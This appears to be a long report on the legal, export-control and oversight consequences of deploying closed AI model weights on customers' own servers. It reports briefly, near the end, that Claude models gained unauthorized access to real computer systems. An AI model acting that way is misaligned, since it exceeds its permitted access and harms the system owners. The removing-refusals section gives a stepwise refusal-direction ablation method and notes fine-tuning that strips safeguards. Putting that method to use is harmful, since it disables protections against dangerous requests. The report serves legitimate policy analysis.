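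After a leak, the developer may have a better claim. The Federal Circuit uses the imaginary negotiation when a copyright owner can't show lost sales or a fall in the value of its work, but a developer whose customers leave because the model is free online might be able to show both. It would still have to prove that the infringement caused the loss. If the agency's ten copies all carry the same fingerprint, the developer can't use it to show whether the thief took an illegal backup or the licensed original.

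Developers can improve their position when they write the contract. In *Thoroughbred Software v. Dice*, a 2007 case that the Federal Circuit discussed, another appeals court required payment for unused copies as well as used ones, under a license that charged a fee for each copy and forbade any others. A weight license could set a price for every copy, including backups, whether or not anyone runs it. It could also state that the site limits, security measures and logging are conditions of the license, so that the developer would not have to spend years arguing that emails implied them. And it could treat missing logs as evidence against the customer, so that the customer would not benefit from keeping poor records.

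The contract could also set the amount the customer would owe for a leak. American courts may refuse to enforce that amount if it looks like a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss. A large amount would be defensible for a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, but few hospitals would agree to such a term, and even fewer would be able to pay.

Unlimited liability is of limited value if the customer can't pay. Mistral AI's partner terms cap its liability to the customer at a year's fees, but leave both sides' liability uncapped for breaching the license, the usage restrictions or the confidentiality clause. Cohere caps only its own liability. A large bank has enough money for these terms to deter it. With a smaller customer, the developer might do better to require insurance or decide that the site isn't worth the risk.

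A court can also order a company to stop using a model or delete its copies, and Cohere reserves the right to seek such an order in any suitable court. An order may be more useful than damages against a former customer that keeps running the model, but it achieves very little once the weights are public.

### When the customer is a government

Bitmanagement sued under a US law that allows copyright owners to sue the federal government only in the Court of Federal Claims, and only for "reasonable and entire compensation". The Federal Circuit has compared the government to someone who takes a compulsory license. The government pays for what it took, but no punitive damages. This kind of lawsuit is therefore unlikely to produce an order that makes an agency delete a developer's model weights. The law also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, which could matter for a model on an overseas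 base.

Owners who can't prove their losses sometimes ask for statutory damages, amounts set by law in place of the actual loss. The copyright statute sets a range of $750 to $30,000. Bitmanagement didn't ask for statutory damages, and they would be trivial for a leading AI model.

A developer may also have a claim for breach of contract if it has a contract with the customer. The Navy had bought its licenses through a reseller, and no express agreement covered the mass installation, so Bitmanagement had to rely on what the emails implied. Cohere and Mistral avoid part of this problem by requiring customers who buy through a reseller to agree to terms directly with them. A government buyer may insist on changing those terms, particularly the choice of court. Cohere's agreement sends disputes to Toronto, while Mistral's partner terms send them to Paris, or to Santa Clara County, California,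 for American customers.

American states have even more protection than the federal government. In *Allen v. Cooper* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that copyright owners couldn't use a federal statute to sue states for damages without the states' consent. A public university hospital may count as part of the state, so a developer should check before treating it like a private one.

Foreign governments generally have immunity in other countries' courts, with exceptions for commercial dealings such as buying software. Those exceptions may not cover an intelligence service that secretly copies the weights, because it isn't making a commercial purchase. Even if the developer wins in court, it may struggle to collect from a state that refuses to pay. The developer's best leverage over a government is often its ability to withhold the next version of the model.

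### Do copyright and trade secret law protect weights?

Nobody disputed that copyright protected Bitmanagement's program, but a developer suing over model weights might first have to argue that copyright protects them. The software that runs a model is clearly protected because people wrote it, or enough of it, whereas an automatic process produced the weights, which are numbers. US copyright law requires a human author, and a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that an image made entirely by an AI system couldn't have copyright. Developers can argue that their staff chose the data, designed the model and guided its training, and opponents can reply that this effort doesn't make the resulting numbers anyone's creative expression. No court appears to have settled the question for weights.

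European law separately protects investment in databases, but that protection covers collections whose items people can look up individually, a description that fits weights poorly. If copyright turns out not to cover weights, a developer could still sue over the program delivered with them. That would help against a customer who copies the whole package, but not against a thief who takes only the weights and runs them with other software.

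Trade secret law is a better fit. In the United States and the EU, it protects information that is valuable because it is secret, whether a person or a machine produced it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer can share a secret with customers without losing protection if they agree to keep it confidential, so Mistral has good legal reasons to call its weights highly confidential and to tell customers that it watermarks their copies. A developer that ships readable weights with a vague contract is in a weaker position, because a thief can argue that it didn't take reasonable steps.

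Trade secret law normally lets people study and take apart a product they lawfully have, unless they have agreed not to. A customer lawfully has the model, so without the contract's ban on extraction, the vendor's trade secret protection could have a serious gap.

Publication is the larger danger because weights that anyone can download are hard to describe as secret. The person who leaked them is still liable, and a company that uses the files knowing where they came from may be too. Mistral's confidentiality clause has an exception for information that becomes public through no fault of the customer. If one customer leaks a model, the others may therefore no longer have to keep its weights confidential. They would still have to follow the license's limits on using the product and destroy their copies when the license ends.

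### Export controls in 2026

Sending weights abroad can require government permission as well as a contract with the customer. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, shipping software abroad or offering it for download there counts as an export under US rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls within the US Commerce Department, has historically held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export, as long as they can't download it and don't receive code or a license key. A developer therefore starts exporting software when it moves a foreign customer from hosted access to an on-premises copy.

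For a while, the United States seemed likely to strictly control exports of model weights. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first export control on weights. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained that the rule exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones.

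Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes what the rule would have meant for the rest. No one could have exported their weights to arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies based in a group of 18 US allies could have stored them, and only in data centers that met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff. A bank based outside that group could not have kept a leading American model in its own server room, and many banks within the group would have struggled to meet the standards.

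The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. A year later the rule was still legally in effect, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) from GAO, Congress's audit office. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The change also removed the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule took effect immediately, but BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could still revise it.

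As of early December 2026, the United States has no general export category for the weights of powerful closed models, but ordinary sanctions and bans on certain users and purposes still apply. Cohere's license requires customers to follow the export laws of the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and the EU. It also bars them from using the products in, or sending them to, seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A multinational bank that copied a model from its London office to its own Hong Kong branch would break the license.

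The hardware may now be harder to export than the model weights. The November rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. A Singaporean bank's supplier could therefore need a license for the server but not for the model on it.

The US government can also restrict particular models. In mid-2026, it had export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported on July 1, in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, that the Commerce Department was lifting the controls and that Anthropic was expected to reactivate the models. A developer can switch a hosted model off and on again as the rules change. If the weights had already been on air-gapped servers abroad, Anthropic would have had to ask each customer to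 stop using them.

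## Earlier sharing of source code with governments and large customers

Software companies let governments examine their source code, the instructions programmers write to create a program, long before anyone shipped model weights to a customer. Microsoft has run a review program for governments since 2003, and nobody has publicly traced a leak to it. But code that Microsoft licensed to business partners has reached the internet at least twice. Those partners had copies on their own machines, as on-premises customers have the weights, while government reviewers mostly only viewed the code.

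### Microsoft's Government Security Program

Microsoft (2003) announced the program on January 14, 2003. It gave national governments free access to Windows source code through a viewing tool, along with technical documents and visits to the company's offices in Redmond, Washington. NATO had already signed up, as had Atlas, a Russian organization authorized to sign by the country's agency for government communications. The British government joined on January 31.

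These governments already ran Windows on their computers and wanted to check that it was secure. The head of Atlas said that the lack of source code had limited Russian authorities' desire to use Microsoft products. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to share its source code. InternetNews' *Microsoft to Open Windows Code to Foreign Governments* named China, Japan, Germany and Brazil as countries interested in open-source software such as Linux, a free operating system whose code anyone can read and modify. Bekker's *Microsoft Opens Source Code to Some Governments* reported that observers widely saw the program as an attempt to slow the trend toward such software.

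Microsoft identified more than 60 eligible countries, about a third of the world's total, including Russia and China. It judged countries on their laws and attitudes toward intellectual property, and excluded those under a US trade embargo, such as Cuba and Iraq. Governments that joined had to sign strict confidentiality agreements. These criteria addressed the risk that a government would copy Windows, but not the risk that its spies would search the code for flaws.

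Microsoft added its Office software to the program in September 2004 (Redmond Channel Partner, *Government Source Code Review Program Expanded to Office*, 2004). In 2014, it opened its first Transparency Center, a secure building for inspecting code, in Redmond. A second opened in Brussels in June 2015, when the program had 42 agencies from 23 governments (SecurityWeek, *Microsoft Opens Transparency Center in Europe*). In 2016, Microsoft announced plans for centers in Singapore and Beijing. Fortune (2016) noted the worry that China could use the Beijing center to copy technology or improve its spying.

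More than 100 agencies from over 40 countries and international organizations now take part in Microsoft's Government Security Program. They can browse and search selected source code for products such as Windows and Office through a secure web portal, but they cannot change it. They can also visit one of four Transparency Centers for deeper inspection and analysis, though Microsoft typically requires them to review the code remotely first.

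A read-only portal slows copying but can't prevent it. Suppose a product has 40 million lines of code and the portal shows 50 lines at a time. Someone who photographed one screen every second would need about 222 hours, or nearly 28 eight-hour days, to copy everything. A program could do it faster, but either method would leave an unusual pattern in the portal's logs.

### Leaks from companies that held copies

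On February 12, 2004, Microsoft learned that parts of the source code for Windows 2000 and the older Windows NT 4.0 were circulating online. eWeek's *Windows Source Leak Traces Back to Mainsoft* (2004) linked the Windows 2000 files to Mainsoft, a Microsoft partner that had licensed Windows code to build a product for running Windows applications on Unix computers. The archive contained more than 30,000 files from July 2000 and a core dump, which is a record of a program's memory that Linux saves after a crash. The core dump pointed to a computer that Mainsoft's director of technology had probably used.

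The evidence against Mainsoft is good but not conclusive. In Information Security News, a security researcher confirmed that the code named Mainsoft as the licensee but raised the possibility that someone had acted maliciously. eWeek could not establish how the files had left the company. Two years later, Poulsen (2006) reported in *Microsoft Tricks Hacker Into Jail* that the authorities had never arrested anyone for the leak itself.

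Investigators did catch William Genovese, who had offered a copy for sale on his website the day the leak became known. An investigator working for Microsoft paid him and downloaded the code in February 2004, then paid again that July, after which an undercover FBI agent downloaded a copy. Genovese pleaded guilty to unlawfully distributing a trade secret, according to *Hacker Sentenced to 24 Months in Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2006). This is somewhat reassuring for model developers, because he sold the code after it was already on the internet. But because he pleaded guilty, no trial tested whether it was still a secret.

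Mainsoft had only part of the Windows source code, and nobody could turn the leaked files into a usable copy of Windows. The files were still useful to people looking for flaws. Within four days, Microsoft was investigating a reported attack on its Internet Explorer browser that someone had allegedly developed by studying the code. Microsoft (2004) said it already knew about the flaw and had fixed it in the latest version.

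The second, smaller leak came in 2017, when the hobbyist website Beta Archive hosted a 1.2-gigabyte folder of Windows 10 source code named "Shared Source Kit". SecurityWeek's *Windows 10 Source Code Leaked Online* reported that Microsoft had confirmed the code came from its Shared Source Initiative, a separate program that supplied source code to computer manufacturers and other partners. The website took the folder down, but the report did not identify who had supplied it.

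Both cases resemble the Mistral leak, in which a customer's employee posted a working model. A company that had the files for legitimate business reasons lost control of them, or someone with access to its copy passed them on.

### Whether the government program has leaked

No public evidence connects any leak to the Government Security Program. Microsoft said in 2004 that the Windows leak had nothing to do with the program. It had an interest in saying so, but the core dump supports its account. The leak also included Windows NT 4.0, which Bekker did not list among the versions open to governments at the program's launch.

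The origin of a later leak, in which what appeared to be the source code for Windows XP spread online in September 2020, is less clear. An article on the BreachExchange mailing list called the leak unsurprising because Microsoft showed its code to governments, but offered no evidence that a government was responsible. Microsoft told Windows Central only that it was investigating (*Alleged Windows XP source code leaked, spread on 4chan*).

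China's participation made American diplomats suspicious. A Chinese government testing center joined the program in 2003, and Topsec, a security company that grew out of the center, also gained access to the code. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *China Hacks Described in Secret U.S. Cables* (2010), diplomats wrote in a 2009 cable that there was a "strong possibility" that China was using private companies' talent to strengthen its hacking. Microsoft replied that governments reviewed its code in a "managed and audited environment". The article mentions no leak from Topsec and no attack that relied on what its staff had read.

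The lack of known leaks is only weak evidence that nobody misused the program. An intelligence agency that discovered a flaw in Windows would keep it secret and use it, and Microsoft might never learn how the agency had found it.

Even when stolen code surfaces, its owner can struggle to work out where it was stolen from. In January 2012, hackers claimed to have taken Symantec's source code from Indian military intelligence servers. The claim was plausible because, according to Tom's Hardware's *Symantec Confirms Hackers Breached Network in 2006*, Symantec had previously offered its code to the Indian government for inspection. But Symantec investigated and concluded that the code had been stolen in 2006. *Symantec Confirms Source Code Stolen in 2006 Breach It Didn’t Know About* (Rashid, 2012) reported that the thieves had broken into Symantec's own servers. A developer whose model weights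 leak should therefore check its own systems before accusing a customer.

### The dispute over Russian reviews

In 2017, Reuters investigations showed how much a government might gain from source code it could read but not keep. Russia required Western companies to submit security products for review before it approved them for sale, officially to check that foreign spies had not hidden backdoors in them. Reuters' *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017) found that one Russian defense agency had reviewed 13 Western products between 1996 and 2013, then carried out 28 reviews in about the next three years. Cisco, IBM, SAP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and McAfee had all allowed reviews.

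The companies relied on "clean rooms", secure facilities where reviewers could not copy or alter the code. Cisco also checked its code for flaws beforehand and showed only small parts of it. A company that refused a review could be left without approval and lose access to the Russian market. Symantec stopped cooperating in 2016 after deciding that a testing laboratory was too close to the Russian state, and it did little business in Russia as a result.

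The most controversial review involved ArcSight, an HPE product that warned analysts of attacks on computer networks. The Pentagon used it to guard a classified network. According to Reuters' *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017), the Russian company Echelon reviewed the code in 2016 at an HPE site outside Russia. HPE supervised the review and let no code leave the building.

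Security experts objected that a skilled reader could remember a flaw without copying the code. Echelon's directors had written that the company found vulnerabilities in half of the software it reviewed. Its president said he had to report them to the Russian government, but only after telling the developer and getting its permission. HPE said the review had found no backdoors. Other experts said attackers would still have to get past the military's other defenses, and Reuters found no hack known to have resulted from any of the reviews.

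The Pentagon's network agency said HPE had never told it about the review, and its contracts did not require HPE to. By October 2017, McAfee had stopped letting foreign governments review its source code. Micro Focus, which had bought ArcSight, said it would restrict reviews by "high-risk" governments and require its chief executive's approval, according to Reuters' *McAfee's Latest Decision Could Change the Way Foreign Governments Conduct Cyber Warfare* (2017).

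Congress then ordered the Pentagon to stop buying certain technology unless the supplier disclosed whether it had shared code with foreign governments. The Pentagon took more than six years to propose the detailed rule, in November 2024 (Crowell & Moring, *Six Years in the Making, DoD Releases Proposed Rule*, 2024).

A company can stop sharing new material fairly quickly. In July 2025, Microsoft cut back the early warnings about software flaws it gave Chinese security companies. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported that Microsoft had been investigating whether a leak from the warning program had led to a series of hacks. The change did not affect warnings the companies had already received.

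### Source-code escrow

Customers also ask for source code because they fear the vendor will go out of business. Under an escrow agreement, the vendor deposits a copy with a neutral third party, the escrow agent. The contract lists the events that allow the agent to release it, usually bankruptcy or a failure to keep supporting the product. A careful customer also pays the agent to check that the deposit is up to date and contains everything needed to build the program. If the agent releases the code, the customer can normally use it only to maintain its own system.

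Microsoft made a similar promise to European governments in April 2025. It said it would store backup copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court forced it to suspend its services. A year later, *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026) announced a partnership with Delos Cloud, a German company, to keep services running in a crisis. It did not mention the Swiss repository, so it is unclear whether the repository exists yet.

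Escrow would work differently for a closed model deployed on-premises, since the customer already has the files. The customer's main worry would be that the developer goes bankrupt and nobody can renew the license. The escrow agent would need to hold only a decryption key or a license with no expiry date, which avoids creating another copy of the weights. A bank could include this arrangement in the exit plan that DORA requires.

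The release would also weaken the protection of the weights just when the developer could no longer enforce the contract. The model may be the most valuable thing a bankrupt developer owns, and the creditors would want to sell it to a buyer who could still keep it secret. A safer agreement would have the agent issue short renewals for the existing sealed machine and hand over the key only as a last resort. Neither version would let the customer fix the model's faults properly. A programmer can repair a flaw in released source code, but building an improved model may require the original training data and a lot of computing power.

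### Reading code and running weights

Microsoft could keep its source code in-house because customers need only the compiled program to run Windows, and it has sold that program to hundreds of millions of people. An AI developer can also keep its training data and training software in-house, but it has to put the model's weights, the part a thief wants, on the customer's machine.

Reading weights is also much less useful than reading code, because a skilled programmer can find a flaw in a few hundred lines of code but would see only numbers in a few hundred weights. A read-only portal for weights would therefore be of little use to the customer. The closest equivalent is hosted access, which an on-premises customer has already ruled out.

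| Safeguard for source code | Can it protect weights on a customer's premises? |
|---|---|
| Choosing recipients by their laws and record | Yes, but the developer should consider spying as well as copying |
| Confidentiality agreements | Yes, as in Cohere's and Mistral's terms |
| Read-only viewing | No, because the machine needs the actual weights |
| Sharing only part of the product | Only by supplying a smaller or older model |
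| Watching the reviewers | Only if the developer keeps staff on site |
| Recording who looked at what | Yes, if the customer can't edit the records |
| Ending access | For new versions, but not for the copy already delivered |

A sealed appliance can recreate one feature of the reading room by limiting how fast data leaves the machine. A model's answers are small compared with its weights, so a slow connection can still carry them. At a limit of 100 kilobytes per second, enough for roughly 25,000 tokens of English text each second, a one-terabyte model would take about 116 days to copy. An administrator or a hacker on the customer's network would have a hard time hiding such a long transfer. But the limit would not stop someone who opened the machine and read the weights from its hardware.

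Clean rooms could still be useful before a sale. A government worried about hidden behavior in a model could send experts to the developer's offices to test the model and inspect the software that will run it, without taking anything home. The developer should assume the experts will remember any weakness they find, such as a prompt that gets around the model's restrictions. If it sells the same model to two rival governments, it should also decide in advance whether to tell each one about the other's visit.

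## What the developer can no longer see or change

A developer that hosts its own model can watch how people use it, block those who misuse it, and change or withdraw it at any time. It loses most of these powers when the model runs on a customer's premises, and nearly all of them behind an air gap. Many customers want the developer to lose these powers. In a federal case that it lost, Anthropic told the court in 2026 that it couldn't see, change or switch off the copies of Claude that the US military was using.

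### What hosting gives a developer

Hosting lets a developer monitor its users and ban those who break its rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company had shut down cyberattacks sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party that tried to abuse Claude. He said it had also given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the party.

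A developer can also put filters around a hosted model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, programs that sort requests into categories. *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you* (Toohey, 2026) reports that questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation go to a weaker model instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests. It can adjust the filters later without retraining Fable.

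When a developer hosts its own model, it can limit queries, which slows down anyone trying to copy the model or automate an attack with it. If someone publishes a prompt that gets around the model's refusals, the developer can block that prompt for every customer the same day. It can also use what it learns from one account to help protect the others.

A developer can withdraw a model just as fast. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reported that Anthropic received a government order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

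| Power | On-premises, with a link to the developer | Air-gapped |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring misuse | Only if the contract lets prompts or alerts leave the site | Only the customer can do it |
| Banning users | The developer may be able to cut off the whole site, but usually not one employee | Only the customer can do it |
| Limiting queries | Yes, if the developer controls the software | Only through a limit built into a sealed machine |
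| Quick fixes | Yes, if the developer installs the updates | Only when the customer brings in an update |
| Withdrawing the model | Yes, if the machine has to keep checking in | Not before the license expires |

A network connection doesn't guarantee any of these powers. Google can stop its connected version of Gemini by refusing attestation, but its promise to keep customers' data on the premises limits what it can monitor. Cohere's customers can keep a network connection and still give Cohere no access.

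When a model runs behind an air gap, the developer has to build every safeguard into the machine before delivery. These can include a filter, a daily query limit and an expiry date, which acts as a delayed withdrawal. But the filter becomes outdated, and its alerts go to the customer. If a site brings in updates every three months, a finished fix waits about 45 days on average and up to 90.

The customer can do some of the monitoring for misuse itself, sometimes better than the developer can. A bank's security team knows the bank's employees and can ask one of them why he wanted a list of flaws in payment software. But the team can't learn from attacks on other customers, and it offers no protection if the bank's management is behind the misuse.

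### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation requires only a model's answers, not its weights. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained a small Meta model on 52,000 examples generated for less than $500 with an OpenAI model. The result, Alpaca, followed instructions much as the OpenAI model did, although it was weaker in many ways.

Imitating a leading model's harder skills takes far more data. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They presumably used so many accounts because Anthropic limits what one account can do and bans the fraudulent ones it finds.

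A customer with its own server can collect the model's answers without fake accounts. Suppose the server produces 5,000 tokens per second across all its users, and each answer averages 1,000 tokens. It could generate 16 million answers in about 37 days, or in less than three months if the customer used only half of its capacity. The text would take up about 64 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Copying the answers is therefore easier than copying a terabyte of weights, and the customer doesn't have to break into anything on the site.

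Customers that administer the software may also be able to record, along with the model's answers, the probability it assigns to every possible next token before choosing one. Hosted services reveal few of these probabilities, if any. A second model learns more from the full list than from the chosen token alone.

In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this kind of information to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models through the public service, for less than $20. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. On an isolated server, the developer could make a similar change only through the next update, which a customer that wanted to copy the model could decline to install.

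A copy made this way is a partial substitute for stolen weights. It learns only what the answers reveal, and the customer needs staff and computing power to train it. Few hospitals have either, and most banks have no use for a weaker model when they already have the original. The danger comes more from governments that want their own AI industry and from customers with a sister company that builds models. Contracts such as Cohere's forbid this copying, but the developer would struggle to prove a breach, because a fingerprint hidden in the weights usually doesn't carry over to a copy the customer has trained.

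A sealed appliance could limit total output. A cap of 50 million tokens a day would stretch those 37 days to 320 and still allow 5,000 employees 10,000 tokens each. The cap would hinder a customer that wanted to process its whole archive in a week, so the developer would need a way to approve exceptions.

### Removing trained refusals

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as questions about how to make a nerve agent. This training is stored in the weights, so the refusals work without a network connection. A customer that can change the weights can remove the refusals.

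Fine-tuning can remove many of a model's safeguards. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with 10 training examples, for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service, where OpenAI can screen the examples and test the resulting model. When the fine-tuning tools are on the customer's own server, as they are with Cohere's containers, nobody outside the customer's organization does either.

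Another method needs no training. Andy Arditi and colleagues described it in 2024:

1. Give the model a set of harmful requests that it refuses and a set of harmless ones that it answers. Record the numbers that pass between its layers each time.
2. Average the numbers for each set and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, *r*, that the model uses to signal a refusal.
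3. Scale *r* to length 1. Replace each weight matrix *W* that feeds into those numbers with *W* − *rr*ᵀ*W*, which removes the part of its output that points along *r*.

The altered model can no longer produce the refusal signal. Arditi and colleagues made this change to 13 open-weight models with up to 72 billion weights. The models mostly stopped refusing, and their other abilities hardly changed.

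Those models are now old, and developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. Outsiders can't easily check how well this works on the best closed models, because they don't have the weights. Still, a developer shouldn't count on trained refusals at a site where the customer can read and edit the files. Separate filters like Fable's are even easier to remove, since an administrator can stop running them. A sealed appliance prevents both kinds of removal unless someone defeats its hardware protection.

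Customers can have good reasons to want fewer refusals, as when a poison control center needs frank answers about lethal doses. The developer can train a special version for such a customer and keep control of what changes. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the appeals court in April, describes Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies that handle classified material ordinary versions of Claude might refuse to work with. Anthropic still decides which refusals to remove, and that became part of its dispute with the Pentagon.

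### Claude on classified networks

Anthropic was the first leading developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks, according to Amodei. Its brief describes deployment through a "partner platform", so it doesn't appear to have installed them in the Pentagon's own server rooms. In November 2024, Anthropic and the software company Palantir announced that they would offer Claude to defense and intelligence agencies inside Palantir's platform, on Amazon's cloud for secret work.

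This is not strictly on-premises deployment, because companies other than the customer run the machines, but the effect for Anthropic is much the same. According to its brief, once Claude is in use on a partner's platform, Anthropic has no access to the model and can't run classifiers or other monitoring on it. It can't see directly how the military uses Claude or enforce its usage policy. It can influence the model only before deployment, and the government tests each version before accepting it. An Anthropic executive had already said in a March court filing that the company couldn't disable or alter Claude once the military was running it.

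Anthropic made these points because the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, had declared the company a danger to its supply chain. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to require that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic publicly refused on February 26.

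On March 3, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Pentagon canceled an agreement worth up to $200 million and gave its staff and contractors 180 days to stop using Claude for Pentagon work. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to overturn the decision.

### The government's case

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the Pentagon's reasons, which came largely from a memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and its ability to alter Claude's guardrails and weights. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor used Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

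According to press reports in the court record, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the January 3 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. Amodei wrote in February that the company had never objected to any particular military operation.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, was the only outside group to file a brief supporting the government. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can create an operational risk even if the vendor doesn't intend sabotage. This argument is stronger than Michael's suspicion about motives because it would also apply to a friendly vendor. Anthropic replied in its brief that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and then secretly broken them.

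### The ruling

On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Much of the case depended on the verbs "manipulate" and "deny" in the 2018 law. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation in order to deny or disrupt its use. The majority read "manipulate" as skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it. On that reading, the law doesn't require hostile intent, and a company that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks can be a supply chain risk.

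The majority relied on the refusals themselves. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. After the dispute about the overseas operation, the Pentagon couldn't be sure that Claude would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

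Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered that Anthropic still shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". The court therefore didn't have to find that Anthropic could reach the copies already in use.

This answer is technically sound but incomplete. An air gap stops a developer from interfering with the current model, but a customer that wants the next one has to accept whatever the developer has trained into it. The customer can test a new version and reject it, as the government does with Claude. But no test covers every situation, and a refusal could first appear in the middle of an operation. Keeping the old version avoids new restrictions but leaves the military with an aging model.

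The argument is weaker as a reason to act urgently. The Pentagon had known about Anthropic's restrictions for more than a year, and it planned to keep using Claude for up to six months after declaring it a risk. If it was concerned about future versions, it could have refused the next update and bought from someone else. The majority held that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of every contractor's use of Claude.

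### The dissent and what followed

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the law covers intentional subversion by deceptive means. She pointed to the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and to the law's history. In her view, Congress didn't mean the law to cover a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

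Her reading fits the list of verbs better, since a law meant to cover every vendor that limits its product would hardly need to include sabotage. Under her reading, the government would keep its ordinary power not to buy, which Anthropic never disputed.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had already set aside a separate designation in August, which rested on a different law with a narrower definition of risk. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin called the government's record "slim". The D.C. Circuit said it had no quarrel with her conclusions under that law, so the two results can both stand.

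On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. The case was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the label remained in force.

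If the ruling stands, it could also affect companies that install models on government premises. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, quotes Henderson on the majority's reading. She wrote that, under this reading, a contractor becomes a risk once it is "willing and able" to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. A license check enforces restrictions, but an agency that agreed to an expiry date in its contract would have trouble calling that date unreasonable, so ordinary licenses are probably safe. A remote check that lets the vendor stop the model at any time would be harder to defend.

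A developer could remove the Pentagon's objection by delivering readable weights and letting the military fine-tune them. The military could then remove any refusal itself without waiting for the next version. The developer would give up its last technical influence over the model's behavior and most of its protection against theft.

### Who watches instead

Anthropic's brief, meant to reassure a customer, is less comforting to people who rely on monitoring to keep AI safe. If Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude, it can't tell whether anyone is using the model for the mass surveillance its contract forbade. Anthropic itself described the usage policy as just a contractual limitation. When Amodei wrote that the company's bans on two uses had not held back the military's adoption of Claude, he added "to our knowledge". The dispute over the Maduro operation arose from a conversation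 with a contractor, and Anthropic had no logs of its own to settle it.

Monitoring also helps developers find out when a model misbehaves without anyone asking it to. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. On an isolated network, the developer would learn of such an incident only if the customer noticed it, recognized that the model was at fault and reported it. An intelligence agency might be unwilling or legally unable to report it, in which case other customers would go on using a model with the same fault.

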